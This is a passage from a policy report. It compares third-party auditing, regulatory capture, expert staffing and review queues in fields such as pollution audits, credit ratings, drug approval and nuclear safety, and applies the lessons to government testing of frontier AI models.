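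India has since adopted some of the experiment's reforms. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports that software has randomly assigned auditors across Gujarat since 2015 and that companies pay a fixed cost. It doesn't say whether back-checks and bonuses continued. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Yet the same rules list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Neither scheme can be relied on to produce the 80% reduction unless auditors are also paid properly and their work is properly checked.

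### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A bond's credit rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to estimate how charging issuers affects ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

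S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to cut the borrower's interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain the rise.

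A higher rating can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, some of S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. But better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, unless those issuers also shared more information. The two studies leave it unclear how much of the increase was due to leniency.

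Having someone other than the evaluated company pay can create a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investor paying for them. Participants were less biased when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the result. An AI evaluator on a government contract could similarly favour the answer the government wants, but this would be riskier for the evaluator if enough detail were published for other experts to criticise its work.

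### Patent examiners and their future employers

Public officials can have a reason to please a company even when it isn't paying them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied over a million US patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many junior examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications for inventors.

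Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also more generous to firms in their future employer's postal area, as one would expect if they didn't yet know which local firm would have a vacancy.

Several results make it less likely that examiners simply admired a firm's work, approved its applications for that reason, and later wanted to join it. The patent office assigns applications to examiners within a specialist unit more or less at random, so they can't pick the easy ones. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later joined law firms also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't. Patents granted to a future employer also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to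 27% less often.

However, Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that did not find capture. They also cite work by deHaan and colleagues on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American financial law. Law firms that defend companies against the commission tended to hire its tougher lawyers. A lawyer who builds a strong case shows skills that a defence firm will pay for, so the hope of being hired by one can make an official stricter.

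Whether the prospect of a job in industry makes AI testers stricter or more lenient may depend on the task. Someone who finds a new way past a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers want to hire. An official who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable has less to gain from being strict, and could antagonize a future employer. This is a guess based on other fields, but it's a reason to worry more about the final judgement than about the tests.

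### Where FDA reviewers go, and who pays for their work

Moves from a regulator to the industry it oversees can be common, as a study of the FDA shows. Bien and Prasad found that 26 of 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs had left the agency, and that 15 of those 26 worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory professionals. The Hospitalist reported that two others went to government jobs and one to a university, and that the researchers couldn't trace the remaining eight.

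These figures don't show that anyone was lenient. People who know how to assess cancer drugs have few employers to choose from, whether or not they are honest reviewers. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their price, treats such job moves as an indicator of capture but says they don't prove that a particular person favoured industry.

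Restrictions on former officials can also still allow them to influence their old agency. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* describes emails in which FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for the vaccine maker Moderna that they could still lobby the agency indirectly. Both had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals.

Industry also pays for much of the FDA's work. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites figures showing that drug companies provided 75% of the agency's budget for reviewing branded and generic drugs in 2017, or $905 million, up from 27% in 1993. This differs from PIP's payments to TÜV because a drug company can't take its application to a competing agency, and a reviewer doesn't lose a client by refusing a drug. The agency as a whole may still want to keep industry satisfied, because it negotiates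 the fee programme with companies before Congress renews it every five years. The budget share alone can't show whether industry funding changes any decisions.

Evidence about political pressure is thinner. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, reports a mid-2000s survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Of the respondents, 18.4% said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in FDA documents. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the figure doesn't separate requests by politicians from requests by managers. Still, even a much lower rate would be worrying in an agency that decides which drugs are safe.

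### A standard of proof for capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make because almost every regulatory decision benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as regulation moving consistently away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition, showing that a company had a motive or benefited isn't enough to prove capture.

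A letter from 1892 that scholars quoted for decades as proof of capture is weak evidence, because it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railways' way.

Critics of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre similarly told the Associated Press that officials could tone down its findings to please the technology industry. By Carpenter and Moss's three requirements, this is far from an established case of capture.

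| What the claim has to show | Evidence on the American centre |
|---|---|
| An account of the public interest that others can challenge | The centre should publish accurate findings about dangerous abilities, though some details could help attackers |
| A shift away from the public interest and towards industry's | The centre stopped publishing, but companies whose models did well in its tests also lost good publicity |
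| Deliberate action by industry that plausibly caused part of the shift | The critics describe what could happen, not what a company did, and OpenAI had asked for more money for the centre |

The claim fails on the last requirement and is doubtful on the second. Emails from a company asking for silence, or a draft report that became milder after a company complained, would change that assessment. Carpenter and Moss's definition concerns industry, so a claim about politicians needs a similar test that replaces industry with the White House. The centre's informal reporting to a White House office gives politicians an opportunity to change its findings, but nobody has identified one that they changed.

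Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. That seems right for an accusation, but it would be a poor rule for designing an agency, because safeguards against capture are worth having even without proof that anyone has been captured.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. The patent office looks closer to weak capture, since its examiners still judge applications even if they favour some firms. Industry can also weaken or remove rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, so abolishing a regulator because it is too close to industry may give the industry what it wanted.

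### Which safeguards would work for AI

The Gujarat scheme had 42 audit firms in its first year. For frontier models, the AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop on outside evaluators, and only some of those could test for specific risks, such as biological ones. A random draw among two or three candidates adds little and may pick the less suitable one. The regulator could instead appoint the evaluator, which still takes the choice away from the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator similarly needs time to learn a developer's internal systems.

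Central payment is easier to copy. A law could require developers to pay a fee, and the regulator could use the money to pay evaluators a fixed amount that covers a thorough test. There are so few developers that one company might provide a large part of the fund, so the fee would have to be compulsory to prevent that company from threatening to stop paying after a bad report.

A regulator could also repeat some of the evaluators' tests, but it should be careful about tying their pay to whether the results match. When two teams test the same model and only one finds a dangerous ability, that team may simply have worked harder, and under Gujarat's bonus formula it could be paid less despite being right.

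A planted flaw would be a fairer test. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a hidden but harmless flaw trained into a test copy of a model, then reward evaluators who find it. This would measure their effort and skill in finding flaws of that kind, but they could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

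None of this protects an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model. In Gujarat, plants that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, yet roughly three in ten still didn't file. India's 2025 rules give auditors a right to enter premises and take samples when the government assigns them. The AI Office can similarly appoint experts and require access for them. Britain's AISI has no such power, so changing who pays or appoints the tester would leave the developer with its main source of influence, control over access. A government in that position should establish a legal right of access before a more elaborate payment scheme.

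Officials' hopes of a later job in industry are harder to deal with because most organisations that employ frontier-model testers either build the models or need access from companies that do. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that banning officials from taking industry jobs could put talented people off public work, and this would do more harm in such a small field. A milder rule would require staff to disclose job talks with a company and stop working on its models. A second official could also review staff decisions, provided that official actually checks them. At the patent office, supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions but were mostly too busy to do more than sign.

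The Gujarat experiment does not show how to protect a testing body from political direction. A law could require the body to publish its findings by a fixed date and mark any redactions, so that a minister could only suppress a result visibly. Joint tests with another country's institute would also help, because that institute would have its own copy of the results.

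## Recruiting technical experts and keeping them

Officials must understand a test to catch a colleague's bad judgement about its results. A regulator that outsources all its testing may lose the people who can do this. Its best engineers may leave for jobs where they can still run tests, and those who stay may stop noticing when an evaluator hasn't tried hard enough. Nuclear regulators have worried about this for decades because few of them can afford every laboratory and specialist they need.

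### The intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects any company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for the safety work it buys. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) says the company must know when it needs outside work, specify the job, set the standard, supervise the contractor and decide whether to accept the result. The company should also list the posts that carry this responsibility and check that the people in them are competent. A contractor who has trained with the company and works as part of its staff can fill such a post, but the company has to justify its mix of employees and contractors.

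The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same idea to regulators. Its *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* recommends that a regulator know enough to spot a problem, decide whether it needs outside help, and evaluate the advice it gets. The regulator remains responsible for the decision. It should record disagreements between experts, avoid pushing the experts towards a particular answer, and stop contractors from telling a nuclear operator anything that sounds like an official order.

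Suppose the AI Office hires a company to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. As an intelligent customer, the office would specify how many attempts the model gets and whether its safeguards are on. If the model scored low, officials would read the records to see whether the evaluator had really tried to draw out the model's abilities, and they could reject the work if it hadn't. Officials without technical expertise might be reassured by the low score but couldn't tell whether it was right.

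The evidence that regulators need this kind of expertise is mostly indirect. ONR says decisions about contractors directly contributed to the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, and problems in building nuclear plants at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. But companies, not regulators, made these mistakes, and each case had several causes.

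Japan's nuclear regulators are a closer example. In 2012 a parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident concluded that they had lacked the expertise to stand up to the power companies. They had a separate technical support body with several hundred staff, so access to experts in another organization was not enough. Japan merged that body into its new regulator in 2014.

A regulator does not have to run every test itself. The EPA never stopped testing cars and still missed Volkswagen's software, while France's nuclear regulator relied for years on a separate institute for much of its technical analysis. But some of the people who judge tests do seem to need recent experience of running them. This probably matters more in AI than in nuclear power because AI tests change so quickly. Someone who last ran a cyber evaluation in early 2026 would not have seen a model complete AISI's simulated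 attack on a small company, let alone Zero Energy.

Before working alone, a new nuclear safety inspector at the French regulator must observe two inspections and take an active part in three more, according to ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). Most new inspectors must also help review safety incidents. An AI regulator could similarly require officials to help run a few evaluations before they review anyone else's.

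### Three ways to get nuclear expertise

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays national laboratories for much of its specialist research. For example, Sandia National Laboratories developed the commission's MELCOR program, which simulates how a reactor core melts and where the radioactive material goes. The commission's own staff choose the research questions, review the results and make the regulatory decision. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power, so the commission has to watch for conflicts of interest.

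Other countries, including Germany and Ukraine, have a technical support organisation, a separate body that keeps experts available for the nuclear regulator. Germany's is GRS, a non-profit company. The federal government and two states own just over half of it, and technical inspection firms own most of the rest. A support organisation can keep specialists busy between the regulator's cases by working for other customers, but some of those customers may have an interest in what the regulator decides.

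France used the second arrangement until 2025 and then moved its experts into the regulator.

| Arrangement | Who employs the specialists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research contracts, as in the US | Laboratories with many other projects | The regulator competes for their time and may share them with the industry's promoters |
| Separate support organisation, as in Germany | A body that serves the regulator and others | The regulator can become too dependent on its advice |
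| Experts inside the regulator, as in France since 2025 | The regulator | The experts work for the organisation that makes the decision |

The IAEA suggests that organisations working for both regulators and companies use separate teams for each as a safeguard. A large laboratory can do this fairly easily, but an AI evaluator with a dozen people who can run a difficult test would struggle to divide them between a developer and the government.

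### Why France merged its regulator and its experts

Until the end of 2024, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set requirements and authorised plants to operate. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical advice. ASN also had some experts of its own.

The two bodies worked closely together. For example, tests suggested that steel in the new Flamanville reactor's vessel contained too much carbon, which could make it less tough, so the manufacturer had to show that the vessel was still safe. ASN's specialists and IRSN analysed the manufacturer's case together, and a standing group of outside experts gave its opinion. In 2017 ASN decided that the plant could use the vessel but would have to replace its lid later.

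The government proposed a merger in early 2023, and IRSN staff went on strike against it. Parliament left the merger out of a nuclear law that June, but OPECST, its office for science and technology, then studied the idea. OPECST's *Examen du rapport sur le projet de réforme ASN-IRSN* (2023) acknowledges that the existing arrangement had worked fairly well. It still favours a merger because France was planning new reactors and several start-ups wanted to build small ones, and pooling staff and money would help a single body deal with the extra work.

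They also argued that the merger would change less than critics feared, since staff from the two bodies already worked together on individual plants. A single organisation could avoid the confusion that sometimes arose when each body published its own view, and could run one emergency centre instead of two. The study recommended hiring more people quickly and paying them enough to compete with other public bodies and nuclear companies.

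Opponents of merging ASN with IRSN wanted to keep the people who assess a risk separate from those who decide whether to accept it. The trade union CGT argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that the decision-maker should not control the assessment. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale said IRSN was also doing its job well, citing a 2021 report by France's national auditors. The speaker added that IRSN's paid work for others brought in money and helped it maintain its skills and equipment.

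The objection about control is strong. When a separate institute publishes its advice, everyone can see if the regulator ignores it. Inside one organisation, a manager can ask an expert to soften a draft before anyone outside sees it. OPECST's answer was to keep publishing the expert reports separately, at the same time as the decisions based on them. This helps, but the published reports can't show what earlier drafts contained.

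### The merged regulator's first year

The merger became law in May 2024, and the new regulator, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. By the end of that year it had 2,126 staff, including 367 qualified inspectors, according to ASNR. It does most of its technical work in-house. In 2025 it committed only about €211,000 of its €359 million budget to outside studies, less than 0.1%. That figure doesn't cover all the outside advice it uses, because it also consults standing groups of outside experts.

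There is little evidence so far on whether the merger has improved or worsened ASNR's decisions. Gupta (2026), in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, reports that ASNR kept its work going during the merger and set up a single emergency centre. But Gupta is ASNR's director general, and in March 2026 the reorganisation of its main technical departments had not yet happened. Regulators from other countries will review ASNR in 2027.

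The merger has also taken a lot of administrative work. IRSN's staff had private-law contracts and ASN's were public servants, so the new body has until 2027 to negotiate common working conditions, while the two groups keep their different legal status. A government that merged its AI testers into a new regulator could face similar disruption while AI developers kept releasing models.

Regulators can also lose experts to industry. ASNR (2026) says that specialists are scarce and that it wants people to move between the regulator and the companies it oversees, because this spreads knowledge. When there is serious doubt about someone's move to a private employer, an ethics committee, which first met in December 2025, reviews their work over the previous three years and gives an opinion. This is less restrictive than a ban, but it depends on managers noticing the doubtful cases.

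### What AI testers can earn

ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, budgets about €105,000 per employee, which covers salary and other staff costs. A nuclear regulator may not need to pay far more than this to compete with a power company, but the pay gap between public AI testing bodies and AI companies is much larger.

| Employer | Position | Pay before tax |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical jobs advertised in 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
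| CAISSI | Most federal employees, 2025 | No more than $195,200 |
| AI Office | Specialists on temporary contracts | Less than €10,000 a month, before allowances |
| Anthropic | Many research engineering jobs advertised in 2025 | From about $315,000, plus shares |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness, advertised in December 2025 | $555,000, plus shares |

The OpenAI job involved leading the company's work on dangerous abilities, including evaluations. Its salary, excluding shares, was almost three times the top of AISI's advertised range. The comparison isn't exact, because the OpenAI job was a senior management role in San Francisco and AISI's range covered technical staff at several levels. But Anthropic has also advertised research jobs in London, where AISI is based, at more than £200,000.

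Non-profit organisations can also pay more than governments. METR has advertised technical salaries well above the federal limit in the table. A public body may therefore lose staff to an outside evaluator as well as to a developer, and then have to hire that evaluator to do the work those staff used to do.

AISI has avoided part of the problem by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service salaries. At the top of its 2025 pay range, the allowance made up more than half of the package. This lets AISI hire people who would be deterred by the normal pay scale, but a future government could cut the allowance.

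The IAEA advises regulators competing for staff to consider pensions, status, chances to learn and office location as well as salary. AISI can offer staff the chance to test models from several companies, which a single developer can't. It has attracted experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His case shows that a public institute can recruit senior experts, but not that it can recruit them in large numbers.

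Eligibility rules shrink the pool of candidates. American agencies can normally hire only US citizens for civil-service jobs, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work for American AI companies. The AI Office's contract staff must normally be EU citizens, and many of its technology specialists have contracts that can last no more than six years, so the office has to replace experienced people even if they want to stay.

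### Departures and American cuts

CAISI has lost both staff and directors. ABC News mentions the staff departures but doesn't give a number. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that one director resigned in July 2026 after three months. The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the centre had tested. This is a single case, and Kelly was a manager rather than a tester.

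Testers leave because of pay, but also because of politics, uncertain budgets or a lack of interesting work. To find out which matters most, an institute would need to record how long its testers stay, why they leave and who employs them next. It could then see whether those who go to developers are the ones it most needed to keep. Bien and Prasad tracked FDA reviewers after they left the agency, and an AI institute could easily do the same while it is still small.

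CAISI's parent agency, NIST, dismissed about 70 recently hired employees from across the agency in early 2025. A government-wide hiring freeze, with some exceptions, lasted until October. Cuts like these are particularly bad for a new institute because most of its staff are recent recruits, who usually have the least job protection.

Other agencies that could have lent experts to the centre also shrank. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That leaves fewer government specialists who could help design a cyber test or judge whether its results matter for a power company or hospital. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

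The cuts made it harder for CAISSI to recruit and keep people, but they didn't necessarily cause it to stop publishing. A fully staffed centre could also have stopped if officials had wanted it to.

### Virologists and evaluation engineers

A network can reach specialists whom no AI regulator could keep busy all year. This matters in fields such as virology. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while practising virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialisms.

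Even an excellent virologist can't judge every answer a model gives about viruses. An institute that hired one full-time would still need to consult others, and its employee might lose touch with laboratory work. It would do better to pay several working scientists for a few days each.

Secrecy also makes some experts hard to hire. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. An AI agency would struggle to recruit its own weapons designers, and it would have little reason to try when another part of government already employs them.

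France's standing groups show how part-time advice can work. The group on reactors has 36 members and spent 12 days in meetings and on a site visit in 2025, according to ASNR's calendar. For most subjects, the regulator's staff or a working group writes a report, which the outside experts then discuss. Some members work for nuclear operators. All members must declare their interests, but only the radiation-protection group's declarations are public. An AI regulator that used developers' employees in this way should publish all members' declarations.

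These arrangements help much less in finding people who can draw out a model's full abilities. Universities and hospitals employ many virologists, but skilled evaluators mostly work for developers, a few outside organisations and public institutes. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had both worked at OpenAI. Their careers show that these organisations recruit from the same places, but not how many suitable people there are.

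If METR lends an engineer to the AI Office, METR has one fewer for its own work. A network can still make better use of that engineer, for example by sharing one good test so that three institutes don't each write a similar one. But it can't give every member a full team when there are too few people.

It would therefore make sense for a regulator to fill most of its permanent technical jobs with evaluation engineers and bring in virologists and other subject experts as needed. The engineers would also be best able to judge a contractor's work. They would need to run some tests themselves, rather than only manage contracts, to keep their skills current.

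Training is one way to increase the number of evaluators. The IAEA notes that nuclear regulators can usually find recruits with the right degree and work experience, but seldom ones who already know how to regulate. It recommends giving new staff limited tasks under supervision, and sometimes sending them to work at another country's regulator. An AI institute could likewise recruit experienced security engineers and teach them to evaluate models. Some would later leave for developers or private evaluators, but that would be less of a loss if the institute kept training replacements.

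## How fast each arrangement tests

Training more evaluators shortens the wait for a test only if a shortage of evaluators is causing it. In the United States, private laboratories test encryption products, but a public office has to approve the results, and companies have at times waited almost two years for that office to start its review. Regulators reviewing medicines and medical devices also spend months of the review waiting for manufacturers to answer questions.

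### Drug reviews in the United States and Europe

The FDA approves new drugs faster than the EU does. BioPharm International's *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA* summarises a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues of drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. The median total review took 306 days for the FDA's 170 drugs and 383 days for the European Medicines Agency's 144.

Later figures come from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research group that compares drug regulators. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* (Bujar, Dalla Torre di Sanguinetto and colleagues, 2023) splits the time into stages for drugs approved from 2019 to 2021. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the group's medians for 2024.

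| Drugs approved | What the figure counts | FDA, median days | EMA, median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | Total time | 306 | 383 |
| 2019–2021 | Total time | 244 | 428 |
| 2019–2021 | The agency's own scientific assessment | 184 | 218 |
| 2024 | Total time | 356 | 430 |

In 2025 the European procedure took 421 days on average, down from 434 the year before, according to EMA's *Key Figures in 2025*.

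For 2019–2021, the agencies' own assessment accounted for only 34 days of the 184-day gap in total time between the FDA and EMA. Much of the rest passed while EMA's scientists waited for the company's answers or after they had sent the application to the European Commission. For cancer drugs approved in the 2010s, the Commission's decision took a median of 62 days, according to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*. The FDA has no equivalent step because it issues the approval itself.

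Even the 34 days should not be attributed to the network of national agencies, because the FDA and EMA approve different drugs. In Downing's sample, 43.5% of the FDA's drugs were for rare diseases, compared with 25% of EMA's (NovaMedica, 2017). The FDA also uses expedited reviews more often, while in 2024 EMA approved no new drugs under its accelerated procedure.

Single agencies can be slow too. Switzerland's drug regulator, Swissmedic, took a median of 447 days in 2019–2021, longer than the EU network, although its own assessment took only 194. It lost time at the end, in repeated rounds of negotiation with companies over the wording of the drug information. It shortened companies' deadlines, started checking the wording earlier and sometimes imposed its own text. The median for this last phase fell from 171 days in 2019 to 107 in 2021, while the scientific assessment took about as long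 as before.

The FDA's history suggests that money and deadlines affect review speed more than the number of agencies does. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months for the period from 1980 to 1992, when Congress introduced company fees and review deadlines. In the study's most recent decade, the median was 9.9 months.

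### Approvals just before a deadline

A 1992 law lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies but requires it to meet targets for how quickly it reviews their applications. The FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications on time. If it misses the targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and revised results for the share of drugs that later received the FDA's most serious safety warning or left the market for safety reasons.

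| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Revised study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The link remained after the correction, but the revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted that the original study had left out four or five warnings, and said the FDA's records had missed some too. With so few drugs, a few missed warnings can noticeably change the result.

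*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger study, showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Among drugs with priority status, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline in 1997.

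The researchers then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the FDA's deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new serious warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures are adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. But the timing of approvals wasn't random, and drugs with difficult safety data may simply have taken longer to review.

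Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines hurt the final stage most, when officials settle the label warnings and the risk management plan. This fits the Swiss experience, in which that stage can take a long time. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, because patients get useful drugs sooner. A regulator with a deadline could reduce the danger by starting the final stage earlier, as Swissmedic did, or by allowing an extension when a late result raises a new concern.

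### Waiting for a notified body

Private certification isn't necessarily fast either. PIP got the design certificate for its breast implants in 19 days, but under the EU's 2017 rules, a manufacturer with a new high-risk device usually waits more than a year for certification.

The Commission pays for a regular survey of every notified body that certifies medical devices. The latest results, with data up to February 2026, are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). For a certificate covering both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, 51% of the notified bodies that have issued one say it takes 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 31% say 19 to 24 months. The contract takes less than two months to agree in about two-thirds of cases, but more than 1,300 applications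 had waited over six months for one.

At first, the EU had too few notified bodies to certify medical devices. Each one needed a new designation under the stricter rules, and only 18 had it at the end of 2020. By the end of 2025, 52 did, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), a report by the notified bodies' association. Even so, a one-year wait is still not unusual.

One reason is that notified bodies spend much of the time waiting for manufacturers. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* cites an earlier round of the Commission's survey, in which manufacturers accounted for 58% of the process time and notified bodies for 42%. Many applications arrive with documents missing. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete.

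If the whole process takes 15 months, 42% of it is a little over six months, close to the time EMA's scientists spend on a drug. The products are too different for a precise comparison, but the similar times give no sign that private firms assess much faster than public agencies.

Notified bodies may still be short of staff. They seldom cite a lack of staff when they refuse an application, but an overloaded firm can accept the work and take longer to do it. Team-NB reports that the number of in-house assessors at its members fell by 8% in 2025 and the number of subcontractors by 21%, the first drop in staff in more than ten years. It doesn't explain why. Clients may have needed less work, or the firms may have struggled to keep people.

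### Private laboratories and a public reviewer

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run by the American agency NIST, separates testing from approval for the hardware and software that federal agencies use to encrypt data. A vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the product and sends NIST a report. NIST's reviewers send back comments, which the laboratory and vendor must resolve before the product can receive a certificate.

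Vendors can pay for more laboratory time, but that doesn't give NIST more reviewers. ABI Research's undated market analysis, *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, put the wait before a review could begin at close to two years. In June 2024 NIST began to clear the backlog by offering interim certificates after a less rigorous review, which gave vendors an answer sooner but left buyers with less assurance that the product was secure. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing firm atsec, explains that these certificates were valid for two years instead of five.

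The queue is now much better. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which saves daily copies of the official list, shows 205 products in the queue in mid-August 2026. By 24 November there were 182, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) gives the status of 174 of them. NIST was reviewing 72 and dealing with comments on another 20. Private laboratories had to respond to comments on 50, and 15 had yet to be resubmitted.

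None of the 72 products had been in review for more than four months. Only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and eight had joined the line within the past month. The other four had been waiting since 2025, but the laboratory has to pay a fee before a review can begin, so NIST may not have caused the delay. Some of the longest delays were now at the laboratories, where one product had been waiting since January for a response to NIST's comments.

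Faster reviews still take months. SafeLogic, a software company, submitted a product for review on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST was still working through comments on it.

### Why a small shortage causes a long wait

Queueing theory explains how a line can grow so long when reviewers are only slightly short of time. Suppose one team tests AI models one at a time, in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, and the length of each test also varies at random (both following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). If the team can finish μ tests a month and λ models arrive each month, the average time from arrival to result is:

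1 / (μ − λ) months

This only works if μ is larger than λ. Otherwise the line keeps growing.

| Arrangement | Capacity per month | Arrivals per month | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 12 | 10 | 0.5 months |
| The same team, slightly busier | 12 | 11.5 | 2 months |
| Two separate teams | 6 each | 5 each | 1 month |
| Two teams sharing one line | 6 each | 10 in total | About 0.55 months |

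In the first two rows, a test takes two and a half days on average, and the rest of the total time is waiting. A 15% increase in arrivals quadruples the total time because a team that is busy 96% of the time has almost no spare time to catch up after a bad week.

Splitting the team in two doubles the time to a result, even though total capacity and total demand are unchanged. Each half-size team takes twice as long over a test, and one team can sit idle while the other has a backlog. Most of the loss disappears if both teams take the next model from a shared line. (The last row uses the matching formula for two teams.)

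The EMA's committee can share out work this way because it chooses which national agencies assess each drug. Each notified body has its own queue, and a manufacturer has to guess which is shortest. Of the 41 notified bodies in the Team-NB survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300. Sharing a queue only works if the teams can do the same job, though, and a biology team can't help with a backlog of cyber tests.

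The same formula applies when private laboratories do the testing and a public office reviews every result. Suppose 11.5 models arrive each month, the laboratories can together test 30, and the office can review 12. If the laboratories are treated as one team, a model spends an average of less than two days with them and two months at the office. Doubling the laboratories' capacity would shorten the total time by about a day. If the office could review one more model a month, the average time there would fall to about 20 days.

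A government that delegates testing but keeps the final decision still needs enough staff to make that decision promptly. It could instead let private firms decide, as the EU does for most medical devices, but then developers would have to wait for the firms.

### Testing models between releases

AI developers leave little time for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic each took about two months to produce another frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was out by September 2026, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

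Outside testers usually get only part of that time. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Even the American procedure for models with advanced cyber abilities allows at most 30 days. The developer's own staff can start testing before training ends, which gives them a large head start over everyone else.

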